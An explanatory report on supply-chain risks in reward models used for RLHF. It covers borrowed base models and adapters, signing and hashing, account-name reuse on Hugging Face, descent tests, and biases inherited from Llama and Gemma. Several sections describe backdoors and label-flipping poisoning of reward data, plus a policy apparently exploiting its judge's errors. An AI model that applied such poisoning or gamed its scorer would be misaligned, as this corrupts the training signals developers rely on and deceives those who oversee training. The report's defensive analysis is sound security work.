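# Supply chain risks in pretrained components reused inside reward models

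## What reward models are and which parts they borrow

A reward model gives each response a numerical score and is trained to score the responses people prefer higher. Developers use it to train other AI systems on tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as writing a tactful condolence letter. The system being trained, called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

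Almost every team builds its reward model from a base model, a language or vision model that has already been trained, often by another organisation. Anything unusual in the base model can change the reward model's scores. Those scores then shape the policy, whose users may never learn that the base model existed.

### From a language model to a score

A language model takes in text as small units called tokens. At each position it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, engineers replace this last layer with a much smaller one that turns the hidden state at the end of the response into a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the default design. The new layer has one weight for each entry in the hidden state,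 typically a few thousand. Engineers copy the rest of the weights, often billions, from the original language model.

At first the scores mean nothing, because the new layer hasn't learned anything. It learns from preference data: pairs of responses to one prompt, marked with which one was preferred. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \text{sigmoid}(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

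Here r(a) is the score of response a, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a scores 2.0 and b scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer a. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the choice people made. In this example, it is 0.31 if they chose a and 1.31 if they chose b. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty.

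Only the gap between the two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. This also means that training directly adjusts only the contrasts that appear in the data. If no pair compares an answer praising independence with one praising family, the penalty does not directly correct any leaning the base model has between them.

The training is also short. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. NVIDIA's team added the scoring layer and trained the model for one pass through its human preference data, and longer training did no better. According to the textbook, one pass is the most common practice because more passes risk overfitting. After a single pass at a low learning rate, a model of that size probably still retains most of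 what it learned in Alibaba's training.

### Judges, implicit rewards and image scorers

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) calls the design above discriminative. It also describes two designs that don't end in a scoring layer, generative and implicit.

The generative kind, better known as a judge, is a language model that keeps its word-predicting output and uses it to score or compare responses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) mentions two ways to do this: the judge can write a critique, or a score can be taken from its token probabilities, such as how likely it is to answer "yes" when asked whether a response is correct. Some teams give an off-the-shelf model suitable instructions, while others train it further. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained another Alibaba model, with 235 billion parameters, to reason through the strengths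 and weaknesses of two responses, give each a helpfulness score and then rank them. A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a judge built on the same Alibaba model to train a different NVIDIA model. In this report, "scorer" means any reward model or judge whose output serves as a training signal.

An implicit reward needs no separate scorer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to compute one from two sets of probabilities, those of a language model before preference training and those of the same model afterwards:

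$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives to that response, and β is a constant weight. With β at 0.25, a response that training has made four times as likely gets 0.35 from the ratio. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when those responses are compared. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, almost any pair of language models defines a reward in this way, as if one were the other after training, even if the two share no history.

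Reward models that score images need a component that can process them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several such models, including ImageReward and PickScore for images generated from text and EditReward for image editing. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *The Alignment Illusion* that these designs commonly rely on frozen vision-language models like CLIP and BLIP, which relate images to written descriptions. "Frozen" means that training the reward model doesn't change those weights, so preference data can't repair a fault in them. It can only change how later layers use the encoder's output. The same design can be used in robotics, where the reward model compares camera images with a written description of the robot's task.

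### The parts that come from outside

The base model's weights are the largest borrowed part and the hardest to inspect. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and assigns each a number, is normally borrowed with them, because the weights only work with the numbering they were trained on.

The chat template is easier to overlook. It is a small program that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and in open models it is usually stored in the tokenizer's configuration file, as the textbook explains. Every conversation passes through the template before scoring, so a changed template can alter scores even when the weights are identical to the published ones.

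Adapters are small sets of extra weights that modify a larger model. LoRA, the usual method, trains only these additions, not the full weight matrices. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an adapter that the team trained itself, together with the new scoring layer. Adapters can also be downloaded, in which case they need the same scrutiny as any other weights. Reward models for images and robots also borrow a vision encoder.

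A team can also download a finished reward model instead of building one. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released eight, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. A team that downloads a reward model also inherits any problems in its base model and training data, which other reward models may share. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, directly or indirectly used the same base model or had learned from highly similar data. Replacing one highly ranked reward model with another may therefore change less than it seems to.

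Other models can also influence a reward model through its labels. Liu and colleagues began with 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People checked labels in the early stage, but language models and an earlier version of the reward model did all the labelling and filtering in the large second stage. The finished reward model can reflect the preferences of those models even though it contains none of them.

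A training signal can also combine several borrowed parts. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained a new variant of the judge from its earlier Nemotron 3 Ultra and compared every response from the policy with a fixed response by Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Because Gemma's responses serve as the baseline, a peculiarity in them could shift the results even though Gemma is not part of the judge.

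### How a policy turns a small bias into a large one

A slight lean in a scorer might look harmless. The usual training objective shows why it may not be. The policy earns the scorer's reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour, and β is the weight of that penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x) \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

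Each response's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities total 1. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the scorer adds 0.5 to one of them for no good reason. With β at 0.25, the favoured answer's probability is multiplied by exp(2), about 7.4, relative to the other's. Its share rises from 50% to 88%.

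The Bradley-Terry formula converts the same 0.5 gap into a preference of only 62%. Someone who tested the scorer on such pairs would see a mild preference, well within the range of normal human disagreement. The policy shifts much further because its formula divides the gap by β. The table shows the effect of the same bias under other penalties, both when the two answers start out equally likely and when the favored answer starts out rare.

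| Penalty weight β | Favoured answer starts at 50% | Favoured answer starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 60% |

A bias has this effect only if it shifts the scores of responses to the same prompt by different amounts. If the scorer adds 3 points to every answer to a cooking question, the rescaling cancels the extra points. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions lead to the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

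(Readers who go on to Christian and colleagues should know that they write exp(β·r), so their β is the inverse of the one used here. A large β there means a weak penalty.)

Real training only approximates the formula, and many developers have now dropped the penalty it assumes. The textbook lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the reasoning models trained without one, and attributes the change to longer runs and rewards that had become harder to exploit. The five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) had no such penalty either. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, however small its lead. No real run gets that far, but without the penalty, the main limits on the drift are the length of the run and the size of its steps. Relying on those limits is tolerable when a program checks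 the answers, but much riskier with a learned scorer.

A scorer's accuracy on fixed test pairs is not enough to predict how it will behave as a training signal. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found in one experiment that the most accurate judge need not produce the best policy. A separate experiment compared policies trained with off-the-shelf and specially trained judges, all with 4 billion parameters. Among judges that reasoned before answering, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 on the study's quality rating but fell to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf judge's policy was at 542. This drop is what one would expect if the policy had begun to exploit its judge's errors, though the ratings alone can't establish that. Among judges that answered directly, the trained judge's policy led throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476 for the off-the-shelf judge's policy.

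### Planted backdoors and inherited biases

The extra 0.5 in the example could have come about in two very different ways.

An inherited bias is a preference that the scorer gets from its base model rather than from the preference data, and it can arise without anyone planting it. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma score value-laden words differently even after identical preference training. Such a bias is always active, so a tester who thinks of the right question can find it with ordinary prompts.

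A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Duan and colleagues consider an attacker who wants an image generator to produce a chosen concept whenever the trigger is in the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise so that it passes standard evaluation. This attacker tampers with the preference data, not the vision encoder, but the definition is the same wherever the backdoor is introduced. Ordinary test prompts are nearly useless for detecting a backdoor because almost none of them will contain the trigger.

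An inherited bias affects the policy on every prompt where it is relevant, but a backdoor in a scorer can act only if its trigger appears during training, in either the prompts or the policy's responses. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that the policy has a one in a million chance of writing, and the backdoor adds 5 points. In theory, with β at 0.25, responses containing the phrase would end up with over 99% of the probability. But the policy has to write the phrase before it can be rewarded for it. The *Nemotron 3 Nano* run drew 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per step, and at 2,048 responses per step the phrase would appear about once in 490 steps. If the trigger is already in the training prompts, the policy doesn't have to write it first, so the risk depends a good deal on whether the person who tampered with the base model can also influence the prompts.

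Deliberate tampering can't always be distinguished from an accident of pretraining. For example, a supplier could give a base model a constant preference for the supplier's own products, with no trigger. To the team that downloads the model, this would look exactly like an accidental preference, and the same tests would catch it.

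## Listing the borrowed parts and checking where they came from

Before testing a reward model for planted or inherited faults, a team needs to list every borrowed part, everyone who could have altered it, and any evidence of its origin. Most of this work is clerical, but later tests will cover only the parts on the list.

### An inventory for one reward model

Suppose a team wants a scorer for a customer-support assistant. It downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. It also downloads a LoRA adapter that a stranger trained to make this model better at judging answers. The team adds a new scoring layer, then trains the layer and the adapter on a public preference dataset with an open-source library. Its inventory might look like this:

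| Part | Who could have altered it | Evidence of origin to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | The maker and its staff, the holder of the Hugging Face account, anyone who converted or compressed the copy | The maker's signature, published hashes, a descent test |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The same people | The same signature; a person can also read the template and compare it with the original |
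| Downloaded adapter | The stranger who uploaded it, whoever supplied its training data | Often just a description written by the uploader |
| Preference dataset | Its publisher, the people who labelled it | A hash of the exact version, the dataset's documentation |
| Models that wrote or labelled the responses | Their makers, the operator of any service that ran them | Model names and versions, if the dataset's publisher recorded them |
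| Code that comes with the model | The account holder | The source code itself |
| Training library or platform | Its maintainers or operator | A fixed version and its hash; for a hosted service, the operator's word |
| Scoring layer and finished weights | The team's own staff | The team's training logs and its own signature |

The adapter is the weakest entry, and its size makes it easy to underrate. Take one weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 stores two thin matrices for it, B and A, with 131,072 numbers between them. That is less than 1% of the original, but merging the adapter into the model replaces W with

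$$W' = W + c \cdot BA$$

where c is a constant. The product BA is as large as W, so the merge can change all 16.8 million numbers. The merged file also no longer matches any hash that the base model's maker published. The team should therefore hash the base model and the adapter separately before merging them, and keep both originals.

Some items in the inventory depend on other models and data. For example, a model that labelled the preference data has its own base model, which has its own training data. A team can't trace every dependency, but it can at least record the names and versions of the models one step back, so that it can later tell whether a newly reported problem affects its reward model.

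### Four separate questions

Someone who asks whether a download is "the real model" may have any of four questions in mind:

- **Integrity:** are these the same bytes that the publisher released?
- **Publisher:** who released them?
- **Descent:** which earlier model did these weights start from?
- **Training data:** what did the model learn from?

The answers are largely independent. A file can match its published hash and still come from an impostor, and a genuine publisher can misstate which model it started from. Even a model that was built from its stated parent can have been trained on poisoned data afterward.

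Government agencies advise buyers to put questions of this kind to their suppliers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on AI supply chains on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026, with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as co-signatories. The advice includes a "key question" for each risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" for saved model files. The agencies recommend hashes and digital signatures for both datasets and models, but they add that these methods check a file only against its source and cannot detect changes made before publication.

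### How hashes and signatures work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A team with the right hash can therefore detect any alteration, but it needs to get that hash from somewhere the attacker can't edit. If the hash is on the same web page as the file, someone who takes over the page can replace both.

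A digital signature solves this by tying the hash to an identity. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, describes how this works for models, which usually consist of many files:

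1. The publisher hashes every file in the release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest.
3. The user decides whether to trust the signer's identity, then checks that the signature is valid.
4. The user hashes the files on disk and compares each result with the manifest.

The manifest covers the tokenizer's files, so a changed chat template fails the check just as a changed weight would. The coalition advises users to verify the model after downloading it and again just before loading it.

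If the publisher signs the weights only at release, an insider could alter them between training and signing, and the signature would still be valid. The coalition recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

The coalition describes signing not just hashes but also claims about how a model was made, what inputs were used, and its properties, such as a test score. The signature proves only that a particular party made the claim, so it can't confirm what the claim says about the model's descent or training data. The coalition accepts this, and under its scheme a user who catches a publisher in a false claim can stop trusting that publisher. This deters carelessness and some fraud, but it depends on someone discovering the falsehood, and backdoors are designed to stay hidden from users. The paper also states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness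 or robustness.

Adoption of signing has been slow. In April 2024, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, noted that Hugging Face already let developers sign their uploads but that few did, probably because managing the keys was a chore. Newer systems issue short-lived certificates, so publishers don't have to guard a key for years. According to the coalition, NVIDIA has signed every model published in its own catalogue since March 2025, making it the first major model hub to do so. If the maker of the 8-billion-parameter model doesn't sign its releases, the team can still hash the files on the day of download and sign its own manifest. This records which version the team will test, but it isn't evidence of what happened to the files before then.

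### Incidents on model-sharing sites

The best-documented attacks on shared models have used them to deliver ordinary malware. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that several models found in 2023 and early 2024 contained code that could steal data or give attackers access to the user's machine. This is possible because loading a file in some older formats can run a program stored inside it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites 2025 research in which such files were still reaching popular sharing platforms without triggering their security checks.

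The agencies recommend formats that hold only weights and can't run code, which they say rarely have significant downsides. A team building a reward model should follow this advice, but it only protects against malicious code in the file. A learned backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so even these formats can contain one.

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and title, and many programs download models by that name alone. Saraf and Balassiano showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* (Palo Alto Networks, 3 September 2025) that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the account name again. The new owner can upload a different model under the old title, and programs that still request it will receive the replacement.

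The problem is harder to notice when the original author has moved the model to a new account. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name, so users' code keeps working and they have no reason to update it. If the author deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the code loads the stranger's model without interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano examined Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two commercial services that offered models from Hugging Face, and found models on both whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered an abandoned account name, uploaded a model containing their own code, and gained access to the environment that ran it. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. They also found names that could be registered again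 in the code of thousands of open-source projects.

Their demonstration used executable code, but the same substitution could deliver altered weights with no code in them. A team can guard against this substitution by requesting a fixed version and checking its hash. A signature helps only if the team has specified whose signature it expects, because the new owner of an abandoned name can validly sign the replacement with their own key. The Australian guidance recommends keeping a register of the exact model versions the organisation has verified and approved, which is also a good place to record the expected signer.

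### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models, datasets, licences and training details. Under the Australian guidance, organisations should require and maintain both. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish such a list, which covers what is in a product, from signed provenance, which also records how the product was made and can't be altered without detection.

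In practice, AI bills of materials often lack detail. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, then ran an open-source tool that builds a bill from the information on each model's page. Every bill had all the required fields, but these cover only the minimum needed to identify the model. Information on limitations, safety risks and other AI-specific matters was sparse or absent.

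A bill generated this way also repeats any mistakes on the page. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the field for a model's parent is optional and that Hugging Face doesn't verify it. The paper cites earlier research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the site's models, though some of those will be original models with no parent to name. For the downloaded adapter, the bill might contain little more than its name, licence and the uploader's description.

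Training data is the hardest entry to fill, partly because companies often can't or won't publish it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes that, instead of exposing the data, the bill of materials contain references to each dataset, descriptions of how it was processed and cryptographic links, such as a hash. An auditor who later gains access to the dataset can use the hash to check that it is the one listed. A matching hash won't show that the data was clean or that the developer listed all of it.

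Teams can sometimes get around this problem with a finished reward model. The Australian guidance describes reproducible builds, in which developers release the components and instructions so that users can build the product themselves and compare checksums. Few teams could afford to repeat a base model's pretraining, but reward model training is short. If the developer has released the preference data and the recipe, a team can rerun that stage from a base model it has already checked. Large training runs seldom reproduce weights exactly, so the team would compare the two reward models' scores instead of checksums.

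### Testing which model another descends from

When the paperwork is missing or doubtful, a model's weights can show where it came from. The basic method checks whether two models have their hidden units in the same order. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary because shuffling them consistently doesn't change the model's output. Two models that began from different random weights are therefore unlikely to share an order. Fine-tuning leaves each unit roughly where it was, so a shared order suggests a common origin.

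*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether two models are independent. The test pairs each hidden unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then checks whether the pairs line up in the same order. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle, so the test can give an exact p-value, the probability of seeing at least as good a line-up by chance. The user can therefore set the rate of false alarms. With a threshold of 0.001, the test will wrongly link about one in a thousand pairs of unrelated models.

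One test for whether two models are related was run on 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself.

Anyone can hide a model's ancestry from this version by shuffling the hidden units. A second test from the same researchers compares two sets of weights in each layer that have to be shuffled together. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but it still detected the relationship after they retrained individual blocks of layers from scratch. It also works on single layers, so it could identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B became which layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Testing layer by layer should suit reward models, since only their final layer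 is new.

When weights aren't available, the test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) can check a model's origin using only the models' answers. It sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the possible parent and each control pick the same next token as the suspect. If the possible parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does, the test reports that the suspect descends from it. On more than 600 models, its precision was 90–95% and its recall 80–90%. In a similar mix of models with 100 true descendants, it would find 80 to 90 of them and wrongly flag 4 to 10 unrelated models.

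Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, half as many as the model in the example. The test also works only on models that produce a next token, which includes judges but not ordinary reward models.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool that combines four published methods of comparing model weights and downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 7-billion-parameter model. They checked 15 models with documented parents against 8 possible bases. The tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where it was among the candidates, and raised no false alarms on the other 107 pairs. Because these samples are small, the true false alarm rate could be almost 3% and the true success rate as low as 79%, using the usual 95% calculation. The tool can also estimate the proportions used in a merged model, which is made by averaging the weights of several others. In one such case, its estimates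 were within 0.011 of the published proportions.

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir say people argued over the figure for days before someone compared it with the typical range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. They now print this range beside every score.

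Newer methods are designed for harder cases. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes several candidate parents and uses a permutation test to decide whether any is closer to the suspect model than chance would explain. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and Zhang (2026) compare models by how their internal representations of a text change from layer to layer. They report that this fingerprint survives fine-tuning, merging, compression and attempts to evade it.

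Weight comparisons can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another. The new model may reproduce some of the other's behavior, but its weights start from somewhere else, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a pair as independent. Confirming descent also doesn't rule out poisoning, because a Llama model fine-tuned on poisoned data is still a Llama model. For the team in the example, a test on the merged weights would point to the 8-billion-parameter base but reveal nothing about the adapter's training data.

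Descent tests are probably most useful after researchers find a problem in a popular base model, such as a backdoor. An organisation can then use the tests to work out which of its scorers were built on that model, including any whose documentation names a different parent or none.

### The training platform is a supplier too

A team can check every file it downloads and still lose control of the result if someone else runs the training. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies a platform that tampers with its customers' data. The customer supplies honest preference data to make a language model less hateful. The platform's operator wants to make it more hateful, and controls both the training and the copy of the data it uses. The platform reverses the preference labels on some or all of the pairs that involve hate speech and leaves the other labels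 unchanged.

The experiment used 6,192 preference pairs, a quarter of which involved hate speech. The researchers trained reward models from two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and measured how often each one agreed with the human labels in a clean test set:

| Share of hate-speech pairs reversed | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
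| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

At the 25% level, the platform reversed only about 390 pairs, or 6% of the dataset, and accuracy fell by one or two points. A customer with no clean model for comparison would have little reason to suspect anything. Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to train GPT-2 policies of three sizes and scored the policies' responses with a clean reward model. The scores tended to fall, most clearly when the platform reversed every targeted label. The pattern was less regular for the largest policy.

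The study shows that the attack can work but gives little idea of how much harm it would do in practice. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the results were judged by a reward model rather than by people. The platform was hypothetical, so the study is no evidence that any real service does this. The risk extends to open-source libraries, which an attacker could modify. TRL, one of the most popular, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025.

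Hashing the dataset before uploading it wouldn't help, because the platform alters its own working copy. A customer could train a small reward model on the same data in-house and compare the two models' scores on sensitive topics. Ordinary prompts on the affected topic would expose this attack, because it plants a constant bias with no trigger. Another option is to record what the training program actually read, but this is useful only if the platform's operator can't forge the record. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which signs a bill of materials that includes dataset hashes during training, and Laminator, which uses hardware attestation for its records.

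### What a signed but poisoned model looks like

Suppose the maker of the 8-billion-parameter model, or one of its employees, plants a backdoor before the company signs the release. The table shows what each check would find, and how the results would differ if an outsider had altered the weights after signing.

| Check | Poisoned before signing | Altered by an outsider after signing |
|---|---|---|
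| Hash compared with the signed manifest | Match | Mismatch |
| Signature from the expected publisher | Valid | Still valid for the manifest, but the altered files no longer match it |
| Bill of materials | In order, though it may omit the poisoned data | In order, unless it includes a hash of the weights |
| Descent test | Correct parent | Correct parent, if the change was modest |
| Hash of the training data | Match, whether or not the listed data was poisoned | Match |
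| Scan for malicious code | Clean | Clean, if only the weights changed |

The poisoned release passes every check. Its signature is genuine, which shows only that the files haven't changed since the maker signed them. The checks are still worth doing because they rule out everyone who handled the files after signing, leaving the maker, its staff and its data suppliers as possible sources of a backdoor. Finding the backdoor takes other methods, such as scanning the weights and testing the finished reward model. Until those give an answer, the team has to decide how far to trust the maker.

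### Country of origin as a test of trust

In US politics, this decision has become largely a question about China. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They argue that a company adopting a model also adopts its developers' priorities and assumptions, and that those developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They add that a model can be adapted, renamed and built into other products without any mention of its origin, and that the behaviour of Chinese models can "differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". As a warning, they cite Huawei's telecoms equipment, because Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

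Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendations aren't law, but a team that hopes to sell to the US government has a commercial reason to record the origin of its base model, whatever it thinks of the security argument.

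Airbnb, one of the companies under investigation, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency report. The committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. DoorDash, also under investigation, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with the developers and had paid them nothing.

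Running a model locally addresses worries about data, but any preference in a reward model's weights will affect its scores wherever the server is. The chairmen's concern is more relevant here. The inventory's column of people who could have altered the weights should include any government that can put pressure on the developer. A listing there isn't evidence that anyone did alter them, and outsiders can't judge all of the chairmen's case because part of their report is classified.

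A developer's country is also a poor guide to what a model contains. The NVIDIA judges described earlier were American products built on a Chinese base model. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* alleged that six Chinese companies had trained their models on billions of tokens extracted from American ones, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. It names Qwen among the models that benefited. If the agencies are right, Qwen learned some of what it knows from American models, and comparing weights cannot trace that influence. Model families also differ in their values by accident, without any government involvement.

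Excluding one country's models removes some possible attackers but leaves others, such as a dishonest employee at an American company or a stranger who has registered an abandoned account name. A more useful policy is to test a part more heavily if its maker is exposed to government pressure, and to test the other parts too. In the example, the location of the base model's maker is known, but the adapter came from a stranger whose location is not.

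## How the choice of base model shapes what is rewarded

Two papers by a group based mainly at the University of Oxford provide the best evidence that a reward model inherits preferences from its base model. The group compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Comparing the scores of hand-written responses shows only how a reward model ranks the responses a tester thought to write. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by asking a question that calls for a one-word answer and scoring every answer the model could represent. Their main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

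Exhaustive token search gives the reward model the question with a single token as the whole response, records the score, and repeats this for every other token in the vocabulary. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, pieces of computer code and emoji. Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token response, so the search always finds the highest-scoring ones, but it doesn't test longer responses.

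The researchers ran the search on ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 on RewardBench. Six were built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. One developer had trained both a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, with other spellings of the word close behind, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest.

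Odd rankings can also come from the preference data. Both of that developer's models scored some words for minority groups very low, even though the question was about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues think the data is the likely cause, because such words appear disproportionately often in responses that labellers reject as unsafe. To attribute a preference to the base model, a tester has to change the base and keep the data the same.

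The 2025 paper gave good reason to suspect that the base model affects what is rewarded, but its ten models were a poor sample for isolating that effect. On its own, the choice of base explained 27% of the variation in how closely the models' rankings agreed. But three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and ranked second, third and fifth on RewardBench, while all the Llama models had 8 billion or fewer and ranked between tenth and twentieth. When one regression included base, developer, size and RewardBench rank, rank accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the base's own contribution was small and only marginally significant.

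### Words of agency and words of communion

In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues replaced the anecdote about love and freedom with a measurement based on two categories from psychology, agency and communion. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words like "success" and "capability", and communion covers relationships with others, with words like "friends" and "love". The researchers used a dictionary that psychologists had already published and validated, so they didn't have to categorize the words themselves. They completed its word stems by hand because automatic completion would have turned "win" into "winter" and "wing".

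They gave the same ten reward models 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half combined three adjectives, three phrases such as "of all time", and three ways of asking for a single word. The prompts about the worst thing check whether a model scores a word highly regardless of the question. Such a model would rank "family" high in both halves, whereas a model that rates family itself positively should rank it high among the best things and low among the worst.

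The results passed this check. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effects were moderate, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen result from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot.

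Llama-based models favor agency words only relative to Gemma-based models. They had an average of 2.3 agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, while Gemma-based models had none. But even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with an average of 3.7, compared with 5 for Gemma-based models. "Llama prefers freedom to love" fairly describes one striking pair of models, but it is less accurate for the group as a whole.

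A second dictionary, which sorts words by moral theme, gave less clear results. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the models were asked about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction for both questions, so they may reflect a preference for certain words more than a difference in values.

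### Finding the same preference in the base models

If the reward models inherited these preferences, the base models should show them too. A base model gives probabilities instead of scores, so Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists by how likely each model was to give them as the answer. They used the smaller Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters. The same pattern, including the reversal for the worst thing, appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and those that had only been pretrained, so it predates any training on human preferences.

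A reward model discards the base model's final layer, which produces token probabilities, so whatever it inherits must come through the earlier layers, in how they represent words like "freedom" and "love". How this happens inside the network is still unknown.

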